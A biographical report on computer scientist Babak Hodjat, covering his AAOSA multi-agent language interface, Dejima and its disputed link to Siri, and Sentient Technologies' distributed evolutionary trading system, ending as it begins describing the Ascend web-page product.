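# Babak Hodjat: from agent-based language interfaces to AI research at Cognizant

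## Doctoral work at Kyushu University: understanding commands with many small agents

Babak Hodjat (born 1967) is a British computer scientist and entrepreneur. He is known mainly for a method of interpreting spoken and typed commands that he and two colleagues developed at Kyushu University in Japan in the late 1990s. The method became the basis of the company Dejima, and many biographies connect it with Apple's Siri. Hodjat now leads AI research at Cognizant, an IT services company whose *Our experts* page gives his title as Chief AI Officer. Reuters' *Threat to large IT firms 'overblown', Cognizant's AI chief says* (2026) uses the same title in its text but an older one, Chief Technology Officer AI, in a photo caption. Other details about Hodjat also vary between sources.

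Hodjat studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran from 1986 to 1995 and earned a master's degree in software engineering there. He moved to Kyushu University in 1997 and to California in 1998, where he co-founded Dejima. Sybase iAnywhere, a maker of mobile software, bought Dejima in April 2004 and employed Hodjat as senior director of engineering until 2008. Around 2007 he helped set up Genetic Finance, which took the name Sentient Technologies in 2014. He became its chief executive in February 2017 and later moved to Cognizant.

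In this report, an agent is a program module that receives requests, decides whether it can handle them, and acts on them or passes them on. A multi-agent system is software in which several agents, each with a limited job, work together by exchanging messages. An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions by keeping the better of many candidates, then varying and recombining them over many generations. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that can produce language and follow instructions. The agents in Hodjat's recent work are LLMs, but those in his 1990s work were small modules, the simplest of which did little more than look for keywords.

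### From Tehran to Fukuoka

Before he went to Japan, Hodjat published *Introducing a dynamic problem solving scheme based on a learning algorithm* (Hodjat and Shahrzad, 1994) with Hormoz Shahrzad, a fellow student in the computer department at Sharif. The paper proposed a new way of solving problems inside an artificial-life program, which is software that imitates the processes of living populations. The two built a prototype to test the method and compare it with similar schemes, and presented the work at an IEEE conference in Orlando that summer. Shahrzad later worked with Hodjat again at Sentient.

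In *Developer of the Natural Language Interface behind Apple's Siri* (2024), an interview for Kyushu University's magazine, Hodjat says he arrived in April 1997. He had already been corresponding with Makoto Amamiya, a professor there whom he describes as a leading expert in distributed AI, which divides a problem among cooperating programs. Amamiya invited him into the laboratory while Hodjat was still taking a six-month Japanese course. Hodjat credits Amamiya with pushing him towards less conservative methods and insisting on sound mathematics and proof.

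Cognizant describes Hodjat's doctorate as a Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence, while the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Babak Hodjat*, gives the field as Machine Intelligence. Hodjat's papers from 1998 list the address of Kyushu's Department of Intelligent Systems, so these may be two English names for the same field. Neither biography gives a year. The date given elsewhere is 2003, five years after the move to California, but the university's own interview does not mention it and no thesis record has been found to confirm it.

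The introduction to the interview dates Hodjat's publications on the Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA) from 1997, but this seems to be a confusion with the year he arrived. Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya (1998) presented the design in *An Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture* at a conference in Singapore in November 1998. Christopher Savoie worked in the same department and later shared the patents.

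### Inside an AAOSA agent

Programs had acquired more features than people could find. In *Adaptive Interaction Using the Adaptive Agent Oriented Software Architecture (AAOSA)*, Hodjat and Amamiya describe users who do not know whether a program can do what they want, cannot easily reach the functions they know about, and have to guess which action would get a task done. They wanted an interface that would accept free phrasing and ask a question only when the user or the program was in doubt. They divided the job of understanding language among many modules instead of building one large component for it.

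Each module, or agent, has two parts. The "white box" is common to all agents and holds a communications unit and a rewards unit. The "black box" does the agent's own task, which in a map program might be zooming or scrolling. Designers can write the black box any way they like, as long as it communicates with other agents only through the white box. They can also attach a white box to an existing program, and need to know only how that program communicates.

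When a request arrives, the communications unit checks its interpretation policy, which in the simplest version is a table that matches words to actions. A map agent might send requests containing "go" or "shift" to a scrolling agent, and those containing "bigger", "magnify" or "I can't see" to a zooming agent. The agent also keeps an address book of other agents worth contacting, and new agents can add themselves to it while the program runs. Engineers write the first entries by hand so that the system works from the start. The agent learns later policy entries from experience with each user separately, and a reset erases them.

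Hodjat and colleagues allow for imperfect matches. Each agent finds the stored pattern closest to the request and calculates a degree of confidence. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the agent forwards the request to another agent that it trusts to handle it. If there is no such agent, it either forwards the request anyway or picks an action at random, with the odds weighted by confidence. Picking at random probably helps the program learn, since it would get no feedback on uncertain readings if it never tried them.

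That feedback is the business of the rewards unit:

- A special feedback agent interprets the user's behaviour. A repeated command, a satisfied or dissatisfied remark, or a pause can each count as a judgement on the last response.
- The feedback agent turns the judgement into a numerical reward and tags it with the request that it concerns. Each agent has kept a note of what it did with that request.
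- The reward goes to the output end of the system and travels back through the agents that took part. Each one works out what share it deserves and passes the rest to the agent that sent it the request.
- Each agent then adjusts its interpretation policy and address book.

The 1998 papers are much more definite about where in the system learning should happen than about how. The design has no formula for dividing a reward, and Hodjat and colleagues explicitly decline to propose a way of storing and updating the policies, though they sketch the steps a suitable learning algorithm might follow.

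### The map example: "move it closer"

Both papers use a travel map, simplified from an earlier program by Adam Cheyer, who later co-founded Siri, and Luc Julia. The user can shift or magnify the map, or ask about places on it. The agents form a rough tree. An input regulator near the top receives text and pointer movements and works out whether they belong together, as when someone types "Information on this" and then points at a hotel. An information agent and a map view-port agent are below it. The information agent has agents for hotels, restaurants and general information further down, and the view-port agent has a shifting agent and a magnification agent beneath it.

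Five messages do most of the work. The 1998 example includes MAYBE-MINE without defining it; the definition here comes from the later patent.

| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IS-THIS-YOURS? | A query to the agents below: does this request fall within your area? |
| IT-IS-MINE | A reply that claims the request |
| NOT-MINE | A reply that declines it |
| MAYBE-MINE | A reply that more than one agent further down claims the request, and the claims conflict |
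| THIS-IS-YOURS | An instruction to take the request and deal with it |

For a simple request such as "Map to the right", the input regulator matches the word "map" and sends the request to the view-port agent as THIS-IS-YOURS. The view-port agent has no matching entry, so it queries the two agents below it. The magnification agent replies NOT-MINE. The shifting agent recognises "right", replies IT-IS-MINE and handles the request.

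"Move it closer" is more awkward, because it could plausibly mean either zooming in or sliding the map across. Hodjat and Amamiya trace what happens:

1. The phrase reaches the input regulator as an IS-THIS-YOURS? message, and the regulator sends the same query to the information agent and the view-port agent.
2. All the agents beneath the information agent reply NOT-MINE, so the information agent replies NOT-MINE as well.
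3. The magnification agent and the shifting agent both reply IT-IS-MINE.
4. The view-port agent now has two conflicting claims, and reports this to the input regulator as MAYBE-MINE.
5. The regulator has no positive reply from an agent with a higher priority, so it tells the view-port agent to resolve the conflict.
6. The view-port agent asks the user whether the phrase means magnification or shifting, and the user chooses magnification.
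7. The view-port agent stores the answer, then sends the phrase to the magnification agent as THIS-IS-YOURS.
8. The magnification agent translates the phrase into "zoom in" and passes that to the output agent, which enlarges the map.

The next time this user types "move it closer", the view-port agent can route the phrase without asking. The user answered one question with two options and didn't have to learn the program's term for the function. The new knowledge is stored in the agent where the confusion arose, so nothing else in the tree has to change.

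In the university interview, Hodjat says that, unlike earlier methods, this one did not need a complete understanding of a language. The map example supports this, since no agent analyses the whole sentence and each looks only for the few words that matter to its job. This is sensible when a program has a dozen functions, but it also means that the system can understand a request only as a choice among those functions.

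### What the papers do not establish

Neither paper reports accuracy, error rates, user trials or counts of how often the system had to ask a question. The evaluation section of *Adaptive Interaction* lists expected benefits, such as running agents in parallel and reusing them in other programs. The closest thing to a result is a remark that, even with a simple implementation, distributing the learning "resulted in an effective system". It seems reasonable to treat the 1998 work as a design with a working demonstration, not as evidence that the design interpreted commands better than the alternatives.

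The learning was also modest. Its simplest form memorises the user's answer, and Hodjat and Amamiya acknowledge that this neither generalises to similar phrases nor takes account of what came before. A system that has memorised "move it closer" may not handle "bring it nearer". In an example from the Singapore paper, changing a request slightly, to "Shift the view to the right", causes a new contradiction. Hodjat and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify "view" as an informative word and add a rule about it. That would be a step towards generalising, but they only outline it.

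Perhaps the method's most important limit is its dependence on the designer, who has to decide what each agent is responsible for. Hodjat and Amamiya concede that success depends on how well the designer does this. The method works well if each agent has a small, distinct area of responsibility, because then each has little to learn and conflicts are easy to locate. They suggest that a future system could detect agents with many contradictions and add new agents there. Eventually an overloaded agent might divide into two and split its knowledge between them.

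They also suggest removing redundant agents by evolutionary methods. The Singapore paper adds that, since every agent receives rewards, the system could delete the poor performers and treat the adjustable settings of the rest as genes. These ideas reflect Hodjat's background in artificial life, the field he came from before Kyushu. The working example did not include any of them.

In a 2000 article published by the IEICE, a Japanese engineering institute, Hodjat and Amamiya formally treated AAOSA as a kind of parser, a program that works out the structure of its input. They set out to show that the agents could share the parsing of context-sensitive languages, in which the rules for one element can depend on its neighbours. The result concerns what the architecture can handle in principle, not how often the system would interpret a real user's request correctly.

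### Comparison with the Open Agent Architecture

The map example can be compared directly with Cheyer and Julia's, which they had built on the Open Agent Architecture (OAA) that Cheyer and colleagues described in 1994. In OAA, each agent registers its capabilities with a facilitator above it, and messages between agents must pass through one or more facilitators. A single specialised agent handles natural language in the OAA map. Hodjat and his co-authors note that the architecture makes no explicit provision for learning.

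AAOSA agents instead advertise their abilities directly to their neighbours, and every agent does some of the interpreting and learning. Hodjat and colleagues argue that this is more efficient because it reduces messages and does not rely on the capabilities or biases of a coordinating program. This is plausible when an agent can already route a request correctly, but less obvious when it can't. The request "move it closer", for example, had to travel down both branches of the tree, and the replies had to come back up, before the user saw anything happen. The papers give no message counts that would show whether the approach is more efficient in such cases.

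The two designs are also more alike than they look in the diagrams. Hodjat and his co-authors accept that one could get something like AAOSA out of OAA by treating each facilitator and the agents under it as a single agent, then adding learning to the facilitators. The bigger difference may be their purpose. OAA was meant to connect existing programs. Hodjat and his colleagues see this as a drawback because designers have less control over the whole, but it would be the main attraction for anyone with such programs to connect. This comparison comes from AAOSA's own inventors, who compare only the designs and report no test of the two.

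### The patent

The three Kyushu researchers filed a provisional US patent application on June 15, 1998 and a full one on October 30, a few weeks before the Singapore conference. The patent office granted US 6,144,989 on November 7, 2000. *Adaptive agent-oriented software architecture* (Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya, 2000) moves the example from a map to a living room, where a PC with a microphone and an off-the-shelf dictation program controls a television and a video recorder.

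The patent describes the system in use in more detail than the papers do. The text agent can try to interpret a command after every word, dropping failed attempts until the user has said enough. If the user signals that the command is finished, a COMMIT message forces each agent in the chain to resolve any remaining conflict. If the user says "Wrong!", the system can undo its last action, but it cannot tell which agent made the mistake, so it asks a question at each level. It first asks whether the user meant the television or the video recorder, then whether the command concerned power, sound, picture or channel, and so on until it reaches the right agent. Correcting a confident mistake could therefore take several questions, while "move it closer" took one.

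The system also has more ways to avoid asking questions. Agents can compare the priority and confidence of rival claims, or consider which rival handled a request most recently. Using recency gives the system a crude way to account for context, which the memorising version lacked. An agent that has learned a new rule can also send an UNLEARN message so that others drop their copies, which keeps the tables small and quick to search.

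The patent's broadest claim covers a network of agents that routes messages. One agent asks those below it whether a message is theirs, resolves conflicting replies and instructs a winner to handle it. Although the title includes the word "adaptive", this claim does not require any learning. Learning from the outcome appears only in a later, narrower claim.

Hodjat calls himself the primary inventor of AAOSA in the university interview, and Cognizant uses the same phrase about Dejima's technology in its biography of him. The patent lists Hodjat, Savoie and Amamiya as inventors without dividing the credit between them, so the description should be attributed to Hodjat and his employer. The same three obtained a related patent, *Adaptive interaction using an adaptive agent-oriented software architecture*, in July 2003 (Hodjat, Amamiya and Savoie, 2003). Dejima owned both patents when they were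 granted, and the rights the inventors had assigned to it in the earlier one later passed to iAnywhere Solutions.

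## Dejima and the disputed path to Siri

Hodjat founded Dejima in 1998 with friends from Kyushu University, to sell software based on AAOSA. They named it after the artificial island in Nagasaki where Dutch merchants once traded with Japan. According to a company description in The Auto Channel (2001), Dejima had its headquarters in San Jose and other offices in London and Tokyo. Hodjat was chief technology officer, and for nine months from October 2000 he was also chief executive. According to Enterprise Apps Today's *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Antoine Blondeau was president and chief operating officer when Dejima announced a partnership with Global Beach, a software group with clients in the car industry. Blondeau later became chief executive.

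Hodjat continued to develop the architecture, and in November 2000 he applied for another patent, *Interpretation Phase for Adaptive Agent-Oriented Software Architecture* (Hodjat, 2000), as sole inventor. This gives some support to his description of himself as AAOSA's primary inventor, at least for its later development.

### Querying a sales database by e-mail

One of Dejima's products let sales staff look up company records by e-mail. Web pages loaded slowly on the wireless handhelds of the time, and Salesforce.com, which sold sales software over the internet, had found that its customers weren't using them. In an example from CRN's *Dejima Gives Mobile Workers Easy Access To Company Info*, a salesperson writes "Give me all the activity on XYZ account this month". The software matched the terms in such a message to requests for data, fetched the records and e-mailed them back. According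 to InternetNews' *salesforce.com is always just an email away*, it translated each message into XML, a structured text format, before sending it to the Salesforce.com database.

The reply began by restating the request, so the user could see whether the software had misread it. It also included a reference number, which the user could quote to ask for more information or add to the record. If the software didn't recognize a word, it sent an error message and asked the user to try again. This was cruder than the map program's question about zooming or shifting, perhaps because every extra question would have meant another exchange of e-mails.

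Salesforce.com offered the service for an extra $10 per user. SAP Japan had a version that accepted typed questions on a web page. Blondeau told CRN that Dejima could be set up for most programs in four to eight weeks, whereas some natural-language systems took years to adapt. That was the seller's own estimate, and neither report includes figures for how often the software interpreted requests correctly.

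### A user test with spoken stock queries

There is better evidence for a finance program that answered spoken questions about companies in the S&P 500 share index, such as "What is IBM trading at?" Dejima built the program's speech recognition with seven researchers from SRI International, a research institute in California. *Iterative Statistical Language Model Generation* (Hodjat, Franco and colleagues, 2003) describes how they built it.

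General dictation software was slow and often had to be trained on one speaker. Recognisers that followed a fixed grammar failed when people phrased things freely. AAOSA needed neither, because its agents looked only for the words relevant to them. The team therefore built a recogniser to pick the agents' 2,400 keywords out of ordinary speech. Its vocabulary also included 600 common words that were not keywords, and it treated anything else as "filler". It merged consecutive unknown words into one piece of filler, so that it could still use the keyword before the gap to help predict the one after it.

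The team reduced the amount of training data they needed by grouping words into classes, such as company names, and training the recogniser on where each class was likely to appear in a sentence. To estimate how likely users were to mention a particular company, they used the number of its shares traded in the previous month.

They first tested the recogniser alone on 320 commands from ten people, recorded while a hidden person played the part of the computer. The recogniser's error rate was 13.2% at the setting where it was as likely to miss a keyword as to detect one that nobody said (the equal error rate). Five men and five women then tried the complete program. Each gave 75 commands based on set scenarios and 25 of their own, and the program completed 92% of the tasks.

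This is a respectable result, and the 1998 papers reported nothing like it. But the test was small and included no rival system, and Hodjat and colleagues do not define a completed task. They also write that the agents recovered 50 to 70% of the commands in which the recogniser had made an error. That would explain why the program usually worked despite the recogniser's fairly high error rate, but they give no breakdown of the figure. They acknowledge that AAOSA's ability to learn was hard to use with speech, since a recogniser cannot easily pick up new words.

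### CALO and the sale to Sybase

In July 2003 Dejima joined CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), a five-year project to build a software assistant that would learn from its user. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had awarded SRI $22 million for the first phase. In its announcement, DARPA (2003) lists 20 subcontractors, most of them universities. Dejima, Boeing Phantom Works and Fetch Technologies were the only companies. The announcement does not specify what any of the subcontractors would do.

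Dejima remained independent for nine more months. In April 2004 Sybase agreed to buy Dejima's assets for cash and add them to its subsidiary iAnywhere Solutions. An iAnywhere executive told ADTmag that the technology fitted the company's plan to let non-programmers get data on a phone or handheld organiser (*Sybase buys Dejima technology for plain language query*, 2004). It is unclear whether iAnywhere took over Dejima's share of the CALO work.

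Hodjat stayed at iAnywhere until 2008, and his work there included a natural-language system called Answers Anywhere. He and three colleagues there published *CRUSE* (Hodjat, Hodjat and colleagues, 2006), which describes an interface for small screens. The software used the user's situation, preferences and past behaviour to predict which options they were most likely to want, and showed those first. Because the predictions could be wrong, the screen also had a box where the user could type a request in ordinary language. Hodjat and colleagues cite AAOSA and Dejima's sales system among their earlier work, so the box probably used the same technology.

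In 2006 Hodjat also co-founded MobileVerbs, a mobile marketing company, which iLoop Mobile bought in February 2010.

### Three claims about Siri

SRI's *Artificial intelligence* describes how the institute drew on its CALO work to create Siri and spun it out as a company in 2007. Adam Cheyer, Dag Kittlaus and Tom Gruber co-founded the company. Apple bought it in 2010 and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S the following year.

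Descriptions of Hodjat as an inventor of Siri's language technology can mean at least three things:

- AAOSA was part of what Dejima contributed to CALO.
- AAOSA influenced the design of Siri.
- The original Siri used AAOSA to understand language.

These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs more evidence than the one before. Hodjat makes the strongest claim in the interview with Kyushu University, saying that AAOSA was "employed in the original Siri as its natural language understanding component". He was nearly as direct in June 2024, when he called himself "the main inventor of the natural language technology behind Siri" in Tech Brew's *Siri pioneer says AI push could help Apple’s digital assistant catch up*. The journalist wrote more cautiously that Hodjat's technology had "paved the way for Siri".

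The claim about CALO is the easiest to support. DARPA confirms that Dejima took part, and the company probably contributed AAOSA, since that was the basis of what it sold. SRI's speech researchers also had direct experience of AAOSA from the finance program. The importance of Dejima's contribution is harder to judge. Hodjat told Kyushu University that Dejima "played a vital role", but CALO involved more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* lists some of CALO's main components, including machine learning and software for managing its store of concepts, and does not mention Dejima. It also leaves out most of the other subcontractors, so the omission is only weak evidence that Dejima's role was minor.

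### Adam Cheyer as a possible link

If AAOSA did influence Siri, the most likely route is through Cheyer. Ontolog Forum's *Adam Cheyer* lists him as a former vice president of engineering at Dejima, then chief architect of CALO and vice president of engineering at Siri. A later biography from O'Reilly also mentions the Dejima job. Both may well be based on text Cheyer supplied, but there is no obvious reason to doubt them. The dates are less certain. The only source that puts his return to SRI in 2003 is Motivational Speakers Agency, which is not a strong source, though the date fits the start of CALO that summer.

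So Cheyer, one of Siri's founders, had helped run engineering at a company whose main technology was AAOSA, and must have known it well. But he had worked on similar ideas for years before that. He was the chief architect of the Open Agent Architecture, as Bootstrap Institute notes, and Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri* dates his first prototype of Siri to about 1993, several years before Dejima existed. If Siri and AAOSA both divided work among agents, Siri's designers could easily have got the idea from Cheyer's earlier work.

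Stronger evidence would be a feature that Siri shared with AAOSA but not with the Open Agent Architecture. One candidate is the lack of a separate language component, which AAOSA had in common with Cheyer's next system, Active. Guzzoni, Cheyer and Baur (2007) describe Active as a set of tools in which a developer could model an assistant's knowledge, actions and language in one place. In this respect Active looks more like AAOSA than like Cheyer's earlier design. The resemblance is broad, though, and people who had struggled to connect separate components might have arrived at the same approach without Dejima's help.

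### What the original Siri used

Active is also the main alternative to AAOSA as an explanation of how Siri understood language. Didier Guzzoni, first author of the 2007 paper, became Siri's chief scientist. The paper's example was an assistant that scheduled meetings by e-mail and instant message. Guzzoni developed the approach further in a doctoral thesis, *Active* (Guzzoni, 2008).

Marc Weber, a curator at the Computer History Museum, interviewed Siri's founders in 2013. In *Secrets of Siri*, he writes that the team used Active Ontologies, the central idea of Guzzoni's system, to create Siri's AI modules and make them work together. The new company called itself Active Technologies for about a year, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple*. The name may come from Active, a system Cheyer had just published, or the match may be a coincidence,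 since the article says the name was deliberately bland.

Gruber's website offers weak evidence for the same view. Its page on Siri's design, *Intelligent UI*, lists the innovations that the app required. The entry on speech recognition notes that the Siri team did not develop the technology, but the entry on natural language processing has no such note. This fits Xconomy's account, in which the team planned Siri as a text-only service and added speech once recognisers from outside companies were good enough. Siri therefore needed language understanding from the start, before it needed speech recognition.

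Neither Weber nor Gruber's page mentions Dejima or AAOSA. Both are short accounts for general readers and could easily leave out an early contributor. They also don't establish that Active did all of Siri's language processing. But they do document Active as an alternative, built by people who went on to build Siri. The only support for AAOSA as the language component is Hodjat's own statement.

That statement also has practical problems. Dejima's patents and other assets had gone to Sybase in 2004, so a company that wanted to use the software in 2007 would probably have needed permission from iAnywhere. Hodjat still worked at iAnywhere when SRI spun Siri out. In the Kyushu University interview, he says he turned to stock trading "after Siri", in 2007 and 2008. But Siri did not raise its first round of venture capital until October 2008, and the app came out in 2010. His direct involvement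 was therefore probably with CALO or a prototype that came out of it. If that is what he means by "the original Siri", the claim is much closer to the one about CALO and much easier to believe.

The present evidence supports the claim that Hodjat's company contributed to the project from which Siri emerged. Some influence on Siri itself is plausible, mainly because of Cheyer, but nobody has documented it. The claim that AAOSA was Siri's language component may still prove true. A licence from iAnywhere would help settle it, as would an account from Cheyer or Guzzoni of where the language code came from. Until then, anyone repeating the claim should attribute it to Hodjat.

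### Hodjat on Apple's handling of Siri

Hodjat has criticized what happened to Siri after its creation. He told Tech Brew in June 2024 that it had been "well ahead of its time and then fell well behind its time". He said Amazon's Alexa responded faster, did more and seemed to understand him better. He didn't really know why Siri had fallen behind, but suggested that it had passed through many owners within Apple, as technology usually does in large companies, and that Apple had been slow to update it. He spoke as an outsider, having moved into stock trading before Apple bought Siri.

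Hodjat thought that Apple, like other big companies, should have taken language models seriously when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. But he welcomed the plans Apple had announced the week before the interview, which combined small models on the phone with larger ones on servers and a partnership with OpenAI. He preferred this to Apple spending heavily on an even larger model of its own. He also guessed that the models might eventually pass work to one another as agents, though he said he did not know whether Apple intended this.

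## Sentient Technologies: evolving trading strategies and web pages

Hodjat's next company, Genetic Finance, used evolutionary algorithms to trade stocks. In the Kyushu University interview, he says a colleague suggested the idea when he wanted to work on something other than language. He founded the company between 2007 and 2008 with Antoine Blondeau, who had run Dejima, and Adam Cheyer, who was helping to found Siri at about the same time. Hormoz Shahrzad, Hodjat's co-author from Tehran, later joined as principal scientist.

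Finance had not been one of Hodjat's ambitions, according to Gulf News' *Artificial intelligence extends sway to stock picking*, a reprint of Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley Hedge Fund Takes On Wall Street With AI Trader* from February 2017. But markets produced huge amounts of public data, which he called "the fuel for AI". The company worked largely in secret until November 2014, when it took the name Sentient Technologies. By early 2017 it had raised $143 million from backers including the Indian conglomerate Tata and a venture capital firm owned by the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

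Hodjat began as chief technology officer and later became chief scientist. Blondeau was still chief executive in January 2016. Hodjat took over that post in February 2017, after a change of management.

### What a trading candidate looks like

The trading system, EC-Star, used genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary algorithm whose candidate solutions are small programs. *EC-Star* (O'Reilly, Wagy and Hodjat, 2013) describes its design. Una-May O'Reilly and Mark Wagy worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Li Ka Shing Foundation supported the research.

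Each candidate is a set of if-then rules. A rule has one or more conditions, all of which must be true, and one action, which in trading is to buy, sell or hold. A condition tests some feature of the data, and can reverse the test or apply it to an earlier moment. A rule might read: "If the price is above its monthly average, and trading volume was not high three days ago, buy." Evolution can change the number of days, so the designers don't have to decide in advance how far back to look.

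For each row of data, the program finds the candidate's rules whose conditions hold and picks one to act. It can pick at random or choose the rule that has acted most often. If no rule applies, the candidate makes no prediction. The algorithm ranks candidates by a fitness score, which rises with each correct prediction and falls with each wrong one. The trading version seems to have measured fitness in money, since Gulf News reports that Sentient gave each candidate a hypothetical sum to trade with under past market conditions. The system could simulate 1,800 trading days in a few minutes.

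### Testing candidates on idle computers

Genetic Finance saved money by running the search on other people's computers when the machines had spare processing power. Hodjat says many of them were in internet cafes and game centres around the world. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, had used home computers in a similar way.

The program on each idle computer is an "engine" that runs its own evolutionary algorithm. A central server, the "coordinator", connects the engines, which cannot communicate with one another. The process works as follows:

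1. An engine receives some candidates from the coordinator and generates the rest of its population at random.
2. It requests a random package of historical data from a second server and tests every candidate on it.
3. After a set number of packages, it keeps the best candidates and breeds from them, by swapping conditions, actions or whole rules and by making random changes.
4. It reports its best candidates to the coordinator, which stores them in an archive if there is room or if they beat candidates already there.
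5. The coordinator picks candidates at random from the archive and sends copies to other engines. These engines test them on different data and breed them with their own populations.

The coordinator therefore ranks the candidates and leaves the breeding to the engines. It also merges their test results, so if ten engines each test the same candidate on ten cases, the candidate gets one score based on a hundred. The coordinator keeps the original in its archive while the engines test the copies, because the owner of an idle computer might switch it off before it returns a result. If a better candidate displaces the original in the meantime, the coordinator keeps a record of the original for a while so that late reports still count.

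*Maintenance of a Long Running Distributed Genetic Programming System* (Hodjat, Hemberg and colleagues, 2014) describes an example run with 10,000 engines. The team first tries the software on 1,000 engines for a couple of days, and sending it to the rest can take a week. Stopping the run takes another couple of days. The team therefore rarely stopped the system, and a single trading run lasted months or years. The coordinator could send the engines new settings or a new fitness measure while they worked.

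### Age layers and the lucky newcomer

Because each engine uses only a small sample of the data, a poor candidate can get a high score by luck. EC-Star therefore sorts candidates into layers by "age", the amount of data the engines have tested them on. A candidate can displace only others in its own layer. Earlier algorithms also used layers, but based them on fitness or on the number of generations a candidate had survived.

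A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the score is correct predictions minus wrong ones, divided by the number of cases. A new candidate cannot predict the market and is right half the time on average, but it gets eight of its first ten cases right by luck.

| Candidate | Cases | Correct | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lucky newcomer | 10 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Well-tested candidate | 1,000 | 560 | 0.12 |
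| Newcomer after 90 more cases | 100 | 53 | 0.06 |
| Rival in the newcomer's next layer | 100 | 58 | 0.16 |

About one worthless candidate in 18 would do as well as the newcomer by chance. In a single ranking, the newcomer's score of 0.60 would put it far above the well-tested candidate, which the coordinator might then discard. With layers, the newcomer competes only against candidates also tested on about ten cases. The coordinator sends copies of it to nine more engines, which each test it on ten cases. It gets 45 of those 90 right, and its score falls to 0.06. It has now been tested on enough cases to enter the next layer, where it loses its place to the rival. The system has rejected it after 100 cases instead of 1,000, without putting the well-tested candidate at risk.

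The layers also protect promising newcomers from competition with candidates that evolution has refined for a long time, which keeps the population more varied. A later patent, *Training and control system for evolving solutions to data-intensive problems* (Shahrzad and Hodjat, 2022), divides each layer into smaller groups, for example by the part of a problem each candidate addresses. Candidates compete only within their group, so specialists in different parts need not displace each other.

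Age layers cannot remove luck altogether. Fewer than one worthless candidate in 10,000 would get 560 of 1,000 cases right, but a search through trillions of candidates can still turn up many that do. A candidate can also fit a real pattern that has since disappeared. The developers therefore tested the best candidates on data that the engines had not used.

### Evidence that the layers help

Hodjat and Shahrzad (2013) report in *Introducing an Age-Varying Fitness Estimation Function* that partial testing gave results close to those from testing on all the data, with much less computing. They also describe using partial testing to evolve trading strategies. A proper comparison with the full system was hard to run, because researchers would normally repeat an experiment about 30 times to rule out chance, which was impractical when one run might last for years. Hodjat and colleagues acknowledge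 that ECStar "won't pass a t-test," a common statistical test.

In *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System* (2015), Shahrzad and Hodjat compared full testing with age-layered testing on an 11-multiplexer, a logic problem with 11 binary inputs, three of which determine which of the other eight the output should copy. The inputs have only 2,048 possible combinations, so a computer can easily test a candidate on all of them. In *Estimating the Advantage of Age-Layering in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2016), Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen then set out to estimate how much the layers help.

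A multiplexer is a much easier test than a market, however, because its correct answers never change. A trading rule can stop working when other investors change their behavior. Even a large benefit on the multiplexer would mainly show that age layers save computing time, and would provide little evidence about whether the resulting strategies make money.

### Was it the largest evolutionary AI system?

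Hodjat says Genetic Finance built "the world's largest evolutionary AI system", and Kyushu University repeats the claim in its introduction to the interview. Gulf News, drawing on Sentient's patents, reports that the system had thousands of machines running at once and created essentially trillions of virtual traders.

But in their 2014 paper, Hodjat and his colleagues mention a serious rival in size, MilkyWay@home, a volunteer project that also used an evolutionary algorithm and listed 316,902 computers at the time. They write that EC-Star had run on more machines than two other systems, one of which was a supercomputer with 1,008 processor cores as well as graphics chips, but they do not claim that it had run on more than MilkyWay@home. They give no total for the trading system.

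Whether EC-Star was the largest evolutionary system depends partly on what counts as one. In MilkyWay@home, volunteers' computers only calculated fitness while a central program did the evolving, whereas each EC-Star engine ran a whole evolutionary algorithm. EC-Star may well have been the largest system of that kind, but checking the broader claim requires a count of machines active at the same time.

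### The hedge fund

It is unclear when Sentient's trading became a hedge fund. Hodjat says the company was trading with real money by 2009 and launched the fund later, while the university dates his venture with Sentient Investment Management to 2012. In The Lowdown Blog's *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* (2016), Blondeau says that Sentient had been making official trades with private investors' money since 2015, after a longer period of test trades. But in 2017 Gulf News reported that Sentient traded only its own money and planned to bring in outside investors later that year. These accounts could all be true if the 2009 trades were a trial and Blondeau's "private investors" were investors in Sentient itself.

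Employees set targets for returns, risk and how far ahead to plan, and the system chose the trades. It typically held a wide range of US shares for days or weeks and traded hundreds of times a day. Two people watched the trades in case they had to shut the system down, and Hodjat said there was "a red button" for emergencies.

Sentient did not disclose its returns. It said the system was beating internal benchmarks but did not say what they were. The company was not profitable in early 2017. Jeff Holman, its chief investment officer, said that US rules restricted what a hedge fund could say while raising money. That is a reasonable explanation, but it leaves outsiders with very little evidence for judging how well the system traded.

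The system's best-documented success came on a single day in August 2011, when Standard & Poor's downgraded US government debt for the first time and markets fell sharply. Chen Chen, an analyst at the company until 2012, reviewed that day's trades and found that the system had made money and beaten the market. This surprised Chen, who wondered how the system had made its decisions without an earlier US downgrade to learn from. Hodjat and colleagues present readable rules as one of EC-Star's advantages, but people can evidently read a rule without knowing why it works. One good day may also have been luck, as with the newcomer in the example.

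Other investors were cautious. Anthony Ledford, chief scientist at the hedge fund Man AHL, used machine learning to invest some clients' money and was encouraged by the results, but he told Bloomberg that many people promoting the technology were not trading much money with it. An index of 12 hedge funds that used AI returned 5% in 2016, slightly more than the average hedge fund but less than the S&P 500. Hodjat later called Sentient's fund "successful", but there are no published returns to confirm this.

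Kyushu University also calls it "the world's first AI-run hedge fund", while Bloomberg called it "one of the first" run completely by AI. According to Best Practice AI's *Aidyia fully automates hedge fund trading using genetic evolutionary and other algorithms*, a Hong Kong company called Aidyia launched a fully automated fund in 2015 and made 2% in two years. This is not a strong source, but it describes a fund much like Sentient's. Sentient was already trading real money in 2009, so it was first by that test. But if a hedge fund has to manage outside investors' money, Aidyia may have been earlier, so Bloomberg's wording is safer.

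### Ascend: evolving web pages

Sentient's other main product, Ascend, designed web pages. Companies began using it in September 2016 to increase their conversion rate, the share of visitors who take a desired action such as buying something or signing up.

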